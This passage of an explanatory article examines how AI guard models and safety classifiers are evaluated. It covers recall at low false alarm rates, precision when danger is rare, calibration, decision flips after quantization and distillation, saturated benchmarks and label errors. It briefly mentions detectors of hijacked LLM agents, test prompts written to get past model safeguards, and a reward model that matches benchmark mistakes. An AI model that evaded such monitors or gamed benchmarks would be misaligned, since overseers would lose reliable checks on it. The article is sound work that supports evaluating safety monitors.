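With reasoning, the model does slightly better on both of the usual summary measures. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, it catches 50% more cases without reasoning. The gap was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model that Chegini and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task. Reasoning raised that model's accuracy but cut its recall at the same false alarm rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

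Chegini and colleagues trace this to confidence. As a model reasons, it tends to become surer of its answer, whether or not the answer is right. In one example, the probability the model gave to "unsafe" for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Suppose 5% of harmless messages end up with a score of exactly 1, alongside most of the dangerous ones. A threshold can then flag either all the messages with that score or none, so no setting gives a false alarm rate of 1%.

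*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an extreme case of this in a 3-billion-parameter guard model that reasons before it answers. Its F1 on harmful responses was 76.6, close to the 77.3 of Na's own 2-billion-parameter guard, which doesn't reason. But 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, and at a 1% false alarm rate it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

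Reasoning can also improve recall at a low false alarm rate. When Chegini and colleagues asked a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to spot unsupported answers to questions about Covid-19, it caught 70.6% of them at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 26.6% with reasoning turned off. Neither paper tested a frontier model, so we don't know whether the largest models have the same weakness. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms should measure recall at that limit, because neither accuracy nor the area under the full ROC curve shows it.

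### When danger is rare

In the self-harm example, precision collapsed once dangerous messages were as rare as they are on ChatGPT. We can trace the drop step by step with a hypothetical better classifier, with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, run on 100,000 requests.

| Share that is dangerous | Dangerous requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99.0% |
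| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91.3% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

On a balanced test, 99% of the flags are right. When one request in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 9% are. The general formula, with r for recall, is:

Precision = π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

This classifier is 95 times as likely to flag a dangerous request as a harmless one, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 95. On a balanced test, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 95:1. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a flag raises them from 1:999 to 95:999, or about 1:10.

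If attacks become ten times rarer, a classifier's false alarm rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 1%. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. When only 0.1% are attacks, the false alarm rate must drop to 0.1% to give almost the same precision, 47.4%. Since operators rarely know the true share of attacks, the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range.

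Most tests of guard models and similar detectors are much closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems that look for signs of an attack in an agent's record of actions. In the test sets that mixed attacks with normal behaviour, 16% to 86% of cases were attacks, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The paper also tested a simple statistical detector with a seemingly respectable area under the ROC curve of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the detector's precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

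Precision also depends on what the harmless cases are like. When Abbasi and colleagues changed the share of harmless sessions that looked suspicious, the detector's precision at the same 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. So an operator can't reliably predict precision by combining a test's error rates with its own prevalence. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), for example, used Jev to look for bad practices in software automation files. From Jev's error rates on a balanced benchmark, the formula predicts a precision of 77.9% on a set of historical files where 31.5% of the cases were positive. The actual precision was 71.7%, because Jev's false alarm rate rose from 9.5% to 14.9%.

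If 1% of cases were violations and the error rates from AdaGuard's own test held, about 21% of AdaGuard-8B's flags would be correct, compared with 2% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 would flag about 42% of all cases, too many for human reviewers to keep up with. It might well do better on ordinary traffic, where fewer harmless cases are deliberately designed to resemble violations. But an operator who looked only at recall would overlook these false alarms, and accuracy alone would not reveal the 89 missed violations.

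### Confidence

An operator may want to treat a classifier's score as a probability, for example to decide which messages a person should read first. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the cases into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

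Two models with the same accuracy can differ in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose models C and D each label 1,000 messages and get 900 right. Model C's confidence is 99% on every message, so its calibration error is 9 points. Model D's confidence is 98% on 800 messages, of which it gets 784 right, and 58% on the other 200, of which it gets 116 right, so its calibration error is zero. C's confidence is the same on every message, so it doesn't help a person choose which ones to check. If the person checks the 200 messages on which D is less confident, they will find 84 of D's 100 errors.

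For this, a model has to be both well calibrated and less confident on the cases it gets wrong. A model that was 90% confident on every message would also have a calibration error of zero, but it would be no more useful than C.

A model's calibration can change while its accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If the constant is 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%. The confidence moves towards 50% but never crosses it, so the labels and the accuracy don't change.

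Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models and found that they tended to be overconfident. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Three of the guards had the same F1, 66.7%, on one set of answers to such prompts, but their calibration errors were 17.4%, 23.0% and 27.1%. That set seems to have been small, because two other guards got a perfect score on it.

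A newer comparison is closer to a true tie. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA-Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, and compared it with WildGuard and others.

| | LLaDA-Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six benchmarks | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| Calibration error | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| False alarm rate on harmless prompts that look harmful | 12.1% | 23.0% |

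The two classifiers differ only modestly in calibration, and WildGuard was better calibrated on two of the seven datasets. They differ more in false alarms. WildGuard flags nearly twice as many harmless questions like "how to kill a mosquito", and the average F1 does not show this.

A guard's confidence can help identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Na's 2-billion-parameter guard has a calibration error of 4.3%. When Na set aside the half of the cases on which the guard was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. An operator could pass the doubtful half to a larger model or a person. However, *UniGuard* (2026) points out that a badly calibrated guard can also look strong on this test if it keeps only a few easy cases.

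Calibration matters most when misses are very harmful. Suppose a miss does harm C, a false alarm does harm c, and a message has probability p of being dangerous. Letting the message through has an expected harm of p × C, and flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × c, so flagging is better whenever p is above c / (C + c). If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold is about 0.1%. The operator should flag a message when the model is 99.8% confident that it is safe, but let it through at 99.95%. A calibration error measured over ten equal bins can't show whether the model makes this distinction reliably, because every confidence from 90% to 100% goes into the same bin.

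Prevalence also affects how accurate a classifier's probabilities are. LLaDA-Guard computes its probabilities assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Suppose such a model is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test and gives a message a 90% probability of being unsafe, which is odds of 9:1. In traffic where one message in 1,000 is unsafe, the same evidence gives odds of 9:999, a probability of less than 1%. If only prevalence has changed, the operator can correct the probabilities this way. If the messages themselves are also different, the operator needs labelled examples from its own traffic.

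## Do equal scores mean the same decisions?

Most of the tied models discussed so far differed on some other score, such as recall, false alarm rate or calibration error. But two classifiers can match on all of these and still disagree about which messages are dangerous. To find out whether they do, an operator has to run both on the same messages and compare their answers one by one.

In a hypothetical example, an operator replaces an old model with a new one and tests both on the same 1,000 messages, 100 of which are dangerous.

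| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Both models are 90% accurate, but they give different answers on 100 messages. A flip is a case on which the answer changes when one model replaces another. If b cases go from right to wrong and c cases go from wrong to right, out of n cases in total, then:

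Change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

Share of cases that change correctness = (b + c) / n

Here the change in accuracy is zero and the share of changed cases is 10%, because losses and gains cancel in the first formula and add up in the second.

Losses and gains can cancel in the other scores too. Suppose the old model missed 20 of the 100 dangerous messages, and that 15 of the 50 losses and 15 of the 50 gains are dangerous messages. The new model then also misses 20, and its recall, false alarm rate, precision and F1 are unchanged. But only 5 of the missed messages are the same, and 15 people who would have seen a helpline banner with the old model no longer do.

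With two labels, a changed answer always changes correctness, but with more labels, a wrong answer can change to a different wrong answer. For example, a message that should go to a crisis team might move from "billing" to "spam". Neither formula includes these cases, so researchers have to count them separately. If there are w of them, the full share of flips is (b + c + w) / n.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, work out how far two equally accurate models can disagree. If both have accuracy a, and a is at least one half, they must both be right on at least 2a − 1 of the cases. At 90% accuracy that is 80%, so one model can be right and the other wrong on at most 20% of cases. If the models made errors independently, this would happen on 18% of cases, though real models probably find many of the same cases hard. High accuracy limits disagreement, but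 if only 1% of cases are dangerous, two models that are 99% accurate can still disagree on every dangerous case.

### Flips in compressed language models

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips as a measure for compressed large language models. A flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the model is compressed. They applied six quantization methods, mostly to models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, and compared each compressed model with its original on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. One 8-bit method caused hardly any flips. The counts exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may care less about them. Including these changes would have raised the number of flips by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of common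 sense, and by 43% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

Gains and losses nearly cancel because wrong answers change more often than right ones. This offsets the fact that any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer on a four-option question can change to another wrong option. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 of its 400 wrong ones. If 45% of those 53 become right, it gains 24. Accuracy then falls by only 0.6 points, although 54 answers have changed correctness.

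Two studies from November 2026 find the same pattern in models that make decisions. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compressed two of Cloudflare's decision models, Clef (27 billion parameters) and Clef-flash (9 billion). Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, compressed reward models, which score the quality of answers and so can choose the better of two. All the compressed versions below use 4-bit weights.

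| Model | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef, 27 billion | 31,275 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −0.02 |
| Clef-flash, 9 billion | 31,275 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −0.95 |
| Reward model, 1 billion | 2,985 | 60 | 59 | none possible | −0.03 |
| Reward model, 0.6 billion | 2,985 | 258 | 110 | none possible | −4.96 |

Clef changed exactly 1,000 decisions but lost only six correct answers overall. In the last row, gains and losses didn't cancel, and accuracy fell by 5 points, though this is still much smaller than the 12.3% of decisions that changed. The rounding method also matters. A different 4-bit method changed only 6.8% of the same reward model's decisions.

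### Close calls change first

A model's margin on a case is the gap between its two highest option scores. Quantization shifts all the scores slightly. If a model gives "unsafe" 51% and "safe" 49%, a shift of two points can reverse the decision, but the same shift would not change a decision at 98% and 2%.

Shewale and colleagues turn this into a formula. They treat the shift in the margin as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution and a typical size σ. If the original margin is m, then:

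Probability of a flip = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula gives 50% for an exact tie, 16% for a margin of one σ and about 2% for two σ. In the reward models, at least 89% of flips had margins below two σ. The share of decisions with margins that small fell from 25% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 7% for the 8-billion-parameter model, which helps explain why small models flip more. With the gentler 4-bit method, the 8-billion-parameter model changed only 1.2% of its decisions.

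*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found that, as predicted, quantization flipped about half of the choices with the smallest margins in two language models of a different design (47% in one and 51% in the other).

This suggests that an operator can catch most flips by sending low-confidence cases to a person. On Clef-flash, the original model was less than 70% confident on 16% of the questions, and these accounted for 86% of the flips under the 4-bit method that changed the most decisions. Eleven of the 18,125 decisions with at least 90% confidence also changed. The formula can predict too few flips. When Shewale and colleagues used a general language model with 3 billion parameters as the judge, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip under one method, but 37.6% did. Many of the extra flips had margins of three to five σ, where the formula predicts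 almost none.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, estimates the number of flips from how far the probabilities move. This movement is measured as total variation, which is half the sum of the sizes of the changes in the options' probabilities. If a model moves from 83% "safe" and 17% "unsafe" to 78% and 22%, the total variation is 5 points. Across 802 altered copies of 19 language models, the share of next-token choices that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. So an average movement of 5 points would change about 5% of choices. The estimate is useful for reading someone else's report, but Felicio recommends counting flips directly when both models are available.

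### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Flips can be rare on a developer's own test and common elsewhere. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, the small, 421-million-parameter decision model from the comparison with word counts. They counted how often the compressed model's decisions differed from the full-precision version's on three groups of cases. The first group, the familiar cases, used the same questions and labels as Laya's training data. In the second, Laya sorted human-resources messages into 12 categories that were new to it. The third group, the unfamiliar cases, contained public benchmark questions about science, academic knowledge and common sense.

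| Change to Laya | Familiar (1,221 cases) | New labels (273) | Unfamiliar (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (bf16) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| 6-bit weights | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 4.3% | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| Top 6 of 28 layers deleted | 0.9% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Top 12 layers deleted, then distilled | 8.6% | 11.4% | 45.0% |

The gap between the top two options explains much of the difference. The top option was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up on 59% of the unfamiliar questions, compared with 4% of the familiar ones. Using 4-bit weights changed 171 decisions on the unfamiliar questions. Of these, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy fell by only half a point.

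The 21.4% probably overstates what an operator would see on a new platform. Laya got 37% of the unfamiliar questions right, where guessing would get 25%, so many of its decisions were close to guesses even before compression. The group with new labels may be a better guide, since Laya was 84% accurate on it, but it is small. A language model wrote and labelled all the cases in the first two groups. Flip counts don't depend on the labels, but real messages may be longer and messier, and different decisions could flip.

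Felicio's estimate also works less well on unfamiliar cases. For rounded weights, Laya's ratio of flips to total variation was 0.92 on the familiar cases and 1.83 on the unfamiliar ones. When Khan and Tiwari deleted layers, the ratio on the familiar cases was only 0.07, because the probabilities changed a lot without changing which option was most probable.

### How faithfully does a distilled student copy its teacher?

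The last row of the table is a test of distillation. Khan and Tiwari deleted 12 of Laya's 28 layers, which cut its accuracy on familiar cases from 88.0% to 54.6%. They then trained the remaining 16-layer model to reproduce the full model's probabilities. Its accuracy recovered to 87.4%, but 8.6% of its decisions still differed from the full model's. On the unfamiliar questions, distillation reduced the share of changed decisions only from 62.5% to 45.0%.

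A second student had the same 16 layers but learned from the labels instead of the teacher.

| 16-layer student | Accuracy, familiar | Flips, familiar | Flips, new labels | Flips, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the teacher | 87.4% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 45.0% |
| Learned from the labels | 88.1% | 9.7% | 15.4% | 44.4% |

Copying the teacher preserved a few more of its decisions in the group with new labels, but the differences in the other two groups were too small to mean much.

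A student can become more accurate while matching fewer of the full model's decisions. With only 8 layers deleted and no retraining, Laya was 87.6% accurate on familiar cases, and 2.5% of its decisions differed from the full model's. Distillation raised its accuracy to 88.5% and the share of changed decisions to 5.8%. Training on the labels raised both further, to 89.6% and 7.0%.

This is weak evidence about distillation in general, because Khan and Tiwari trained each student only once, for two passes through 2,818 synthetic examples. More varied training data might have helped on the unfamiliar questions. Operators also don't always want a student that copies its teacher faithfully. A perfect copy of da Cruz Filho and colleagues' Llama Guard teacher would, like the teacher, let through about 26% of harmful prompts.

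### Which cases do compressed models lose?

Researchers asked this question about image classifiers before they asked it about language models. In *Selective Brain Damage*, Hooker, Courville and Frome (2019) found that pruning could remove most of a network's weights with little loss of overall accuracy, but that accuracy fell much more on certain images and classes than on others. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) reported that compressed models had disproportionately high errors on a small subset of examples, and that compression amplified existing biases on that subset. They also reported that pruning most harmed performance on features that were rare in the data.

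Later work on language models supports part of this. Khan and Tiwari found that compressing Laya changed its decision on 1.7% of the cases it had got right and 11.5% of those it had got wrong, averaged over several compression methods. Shewale and colleagues found that 12% to 13% of decisions changed on one benchmark's deliberately tricky comparisons, but only a few percent changed on easy chat. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of AI agents, found that quantization mostly made existing kinds of failure, such as calls to tools that don't exist, more common, and that only 0.18% of the failures were new.

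Decisions on unusual messages may be especially likely to change. One of Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests includes requests that fit none of the listed categories. The 4-bit versions of Clef-flash changed their decision on 2.0% to 2.6% of these, compared with 0.2% of ordinary requests. The changes went in both directions, so the model didn't become measurably worse at recognising the unusual requests.

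The evidence that compression harms particular groups of users is less consistent. With one 4-bit method, Laya's decisions changed more often on messages in other languages or in mixed languages than on the rest, by 6.1 percentage points. With another, the gap was 1.5 points, which could be chance. Some of the apparent losses may also not be real. Hooker and colleagues found that the images most affected by pruning tended to be mislabelled or of poor quality, and a network marked wrong on a mislabelled image may have given the right answer.

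### The noise floor

The same model can also make different decisions on the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change a score slightly and flip a close decision. The noise floor is the share of decisions that flip because of the set-up alone, when nobody has meant to change the model.

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured it on the same 2,400 decisions for each model.

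| What changed | Clef-flash, decisions changed | Clef, decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, except a restart of the server | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| The software that runs the model | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| How many cases the computer processes together | 8 | 15 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The gentler of the two 8-bit methods changed 21 and 25 decisions, barely more than the most a restart changed. The 4-bit methods changed about four to seven times as many decisions as a restart did, so noise can't explain most of those changes. One repeat may not be enough to measure the noise. Among three runs of the same 4-bit version of Clef, one pair differed by 4 decisions and the other two pairs by 22 each.

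Khan and Tiwari reran Laya with different batch sizes and with the cases in reverse order, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed, so its noise floor was zero. They used one computer and the same software throughout, so a live service might be noisier. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite another test in which up to 3.2% of a model's answers changed when 64 users, rather than one, sent requests at once.

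An operator who compares a small model with a commercial frontier model should therefore run the frontier model several times on the same cases. If the frontier model's own decisions differ between runs on 3% of them, a 4% disagreement with the small model is weak evidence of a difference between the two models. The operator can't subtract 3 from 4, though, because the effects of two changes can cancel on some cases and combine on others. With one 8-bit method, switching only the weights changed 51 of Clef-flash's decisions, while switching both the weights and the server software changed 47.

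### When does a changed decision matter?

A flip may be an improvement, as 430 of Clef's 1,000 flips were, so the number of flips can't show whether a change to a model is good or bad. Felicio compared two ways of pruning a 4-billion-parameter model that changed nearly the same share of its decisions. One lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that flips are only a warning, and that accuracy may be enough if the real task closely matches the benchmark.

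If all errors are equally bad and the test resembles real use, an operator can reasonably accept a new model that fixes as many errors as it introduces. In safety work, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the operator should at least separate the dangerous changes in decisions from the harmless ones.

Gains and losses that balance on ordinary cases may also stop balancing when someone tries to fool the model. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models math problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong but persuasive ones. In models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, one 4-bit method produced 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones. With a different method and another model family, helpful flips outnumbered harmful ones, so an operator would have to test the version it plans to use.

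Even flips that balance in every category can do harm if the operator has built other safeguards around the old model. In the example at the start, the old and new models each missed 20 dangerous messages, with only 5 in common. Suppose the operator had studied the old model's misses and written a keyword rule that catches 12 of them. If the rule catches 3 of the 5 shared misses but only 2 of the 15 new ones, the whole system now lets through 15 dangerous messages instead of 8, even though the new model's recall is the same.

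Rules based on confidence can fail even when few decisions change. Deleting the top seven layers of Laya changed 1% of its decisions on the synthetic cases, but cut its average confidence from 92% to 35%. An operator who sends every message with a confidence below 60% to a human reviewer would probably send far more after the deletion. Khan and Tiwari mostly repaired this kind of shift with temperature scaling, without needing labelled cases, but the repair worked less well when the labels were new to the model.

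Many changed decisions can also leave the final result the same. Shewale and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, before and after quantization. Across six combinations of model and method, the chosen solution changed on 15% to 66% of problems, but the final answer changed on only 3% to 10%, because many of the solutions reached the same answer. The share of flips on an ordinary benchmark was a good guide to which quantized versions would change the most choices, but the change in accuracy was not.

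## What does a tie mean on a saturated benchmark?

Two models can also tie because the test is too easy to show a difference between them. OpenAI had this problem with its standard test for disallowed content, which measures how often a model responds safely to requests for things like illicit advice. In its October 2025 report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI wrote that its recent models "saturate this benchmark", so the scores were no longer a useful measure of further progress on safety. It planned to stop publishing them and switch to a harder test, with longer conversations that are closer to what users send.

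These are the shares of safe answers that four open models gave on both tests:

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, standard test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Violent wrongdoing, harder test | 81.7% | 79.2% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, standard test | 100% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, harder test | 69.2% | 67.4% | 65.6% | 58.5% |

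On violent wrongdoing, all four models score perfectly on the standard test, but their scores on the harder test differ by up to 16 points. OpenAI doesn't recommend the two safeguard models for chat, and tested them on chat only because people might use them for it. The test measures how a model answers, which is a different skill from classifying.

Classification tests contain easy cases too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave about 21,000 multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks to 114 models. On 8% of the questions, every generative model gave the same answer, usually the right one. Safety questions made up a large share of these. Such questions raise every model's score without helping to show which is better.

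### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when two things are true. The top models' scores are statistically alike, and they are close to the highest score that seems achievable. If only the first is true, they call the benchmark stagnated. They measure saturation with an index that uses the scores of the best model (s₁) and the fifth-best (s₅):

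R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how large a gap chance alone would produce on a test of that size. If the gap is small compared with its standard error, S is close to 1. If the gap is several times as large, S is close to 0. The standard error depends on the number of test items, N:

SE = √( [s₁ × (1 − s₁) + s₅ × (1 − s₅)] / N )

Akhtar and colleagues set N to the square root of the number of items, so a test with 1,000 items counts as having about 32. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they worried that the largest ones would hardly ever look saturated if N were the full number.

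This choice can change the result completely. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test with 1,000 items.

| | Discounted size | Full size |
|---|---|---|
| Items counted (N) | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.2 points | 1.3 points |
| R | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| Saturation index (S) | 0.93 | 0.09 |

Akhtar and colleagues sort the index into five levels, in which 0.93 (from the discounted size) is "very high" saturation and 0.09 (from the full size) is "low". Neither label describes the situation well. With the full size, the index is low even though the test can't reliably separate the two models, because the gap is 1.56 standard errors, less than the 1.96 researchers usually require. With the discounted size, the index can be high even when the test does separate them. If the fifth-best model scored 88%, the gap would be three ordinary standard errors, but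 the index would still be 0.75.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 had at least 0.9. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full test size, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed at the same level. Their order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but a claim that a particular benchmark is saturated may depend on the discount. The last column below shows the index for five benchmarks, recalculated from the published figures.

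| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index, discounted size | Index, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

LiveBench has the highest index of the five, but its top models score only about 79%, so by the definition above it may be stagnated rather than saturated. The index doesn't distinguish the two cases because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling.

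A benchmark's age and size were the steadiest predictors of its index. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests had lower indices, which the formula partly guarantees, since more items mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the test set private gave no clear protection against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit. (Secrecy also helps to prevent test data from leaking into training data, which is a separate problem.)

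Benchmarks can saturate quickly. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, frontier models went from solving 23.3% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, to 80.3% in eight months.

### The ceiling set by wrong labels

Even a perfect classifier would often score below 100% on a benchmark, because some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 messages, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and 30 of the labels are wrong. A perfect classifier would score 97%. A classifier that scored 98% would have to agree with at least 10 of the wrong labels.

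*TamilEOT* (2026) estimates this ceiling for a classifier that decides whether a caller has finished speaking. Based on one listener's check of 197 clips, it puts the share of correct test labels at 97.1%, so a model that scored much higher would be matching the labellers' mistakes. The best model in the study scored 86.1%, so wrong labels aren't yet what limits its score.

Label errors matter more as models improve. On the test with 30 wrong labels, those labels could explain at most 30 of the 200 apparent errors of a model that scores 80%, but up to 30 of the 40 apparent errors of a model that scores 96%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, found that between 42% and 48% of the apparent errors of the five most accurate models were on images it had flagged as mislabelled.

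*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) found an even higher share of wrong labels when it reviewed 1,420 cases from safety benchmarks that its guard model had apparently got wrong. It judged the label wrong in 731 cases (51.5%), the guard wrong in 648 (45.6%), and the other 41 debatable. The guard's developers did the review, and they had an interest in blaming the labels. They also reviewed only the apparent failures, so they couldn't find cases where the guard agreed with a wrong label, and their corrections could only raise the guard's score.

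People often disagree about what the right label is. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, which guard-model developers, including Zaratiana and colleagues, use as a source of training data. The new labels matched the original ones on 72.5% of the prompts, while 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among prompts written to disguise their purpose, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the rest. A one-point difference between two models on such data may only reflect which annotators each model agrees with more often.

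Sometimes both labels are right, but under different policies. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice and block diagnoses. A benchmark that labels all medical advice as unsafe would penalise a guard that applied the company's policy correctly.

The number of labels judged wrong also depends on who checks them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a well-known set of human preferences between chatbot answers. One AI judge decided that 191 of the test labels were wrong. At least two of three AI judges agreed on 118 of these, and all three agreed on only 38.

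An auditor needs to check a random sample of labels, as well as the suspicious ones, to estimate the ceiling for a whole benchmark. *SALUS* (2026) did this for benchmarks on turning questions into database queries. It checked 200 random tasks by hand from each version of a benchmark, measured how often its automatic error detector was right on them, and used the result to correct the detector's error count for the full set. It estimates that about 37% of the tasks in one benchmark, BIRD, have errors (95% confidence interval: 30% to 43%).

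Land and Bikel looked for suspicious labels by flagging questions where stronger models agreed with the label less often than weaker ones. If a label is right, the opposite should be true. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or debatable label, compared with 3% of the others, though a language model, GPT-5.4, made the final judgement on most of the labels. Bad labels can also raise a model's score. Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels on preference benchmarks, while other reward models agreed with 38%. Part of its high score therefore comes from matching the benchmarks' mistakes. It may have been trained on the test data by accident, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

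A plateau well below 100% can also come from a faulty test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 programming problems that the company's o3 model often failed. Some of the automatic checks were so narrow that they rejected correct solutions.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

Researchers often support a claim of parity by reporting no statistically significant difference between two models. When both models have answered the same cases, the standard test is McNemar's, from 1947. It uses only the discordant cases, which are the b cases that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, and the c cases where the reverse happens. If the models are equally accurate, each discordant case is equally likely to favor either model, so b and c should be about the same.

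Suppose an operator tests two models on 200 messages. The old model alone is right on 12 of them (b), and the new model alone is right on 6 (c). A fair coin tossed 18 times gives at least 12 heads about 12% of the time. That is above the usual 5% limit, so the operator can't rule out that the models are equally accurate. But the new model scored 3 points lower, and the 90% confidence interval runs from half a point better to 6.5 points worse. With the same pattern over 2,000 messages, there would be 120 losses and 60 gains, a result that would be extremely unlikely if the models were equally accurate.

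A smaller test makes a significant difference harder to find. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that taking patients out of a medical trial makes a result of "no significant difference" more likely without making the two treatments more alike. Similarly, a developer who tested two classifiers on ten easy messages could almost always report no significant difference between them.

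Medical researchers used to make this mistake often. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In that review, 67% of the reports had claimed equivalence after a test failed to find a difference, and only 23% had used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

The mistake still turns up in comparisons of AI models. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compares a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that needs much less computation, with a fine-tuned language model on 546 descriptions of symptoms. Their accuracies differed by 1.28 points, or seven cases. Because McNemar's test found no significant difference, the paper calls the support vector machine a statistically defensible alternative. If exactly one of the two models was right on 10% of the cases, the 90%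 confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.9 to 3.5 points. The test therefore doesn't show that the support vector machine is good enough, though it may well be.

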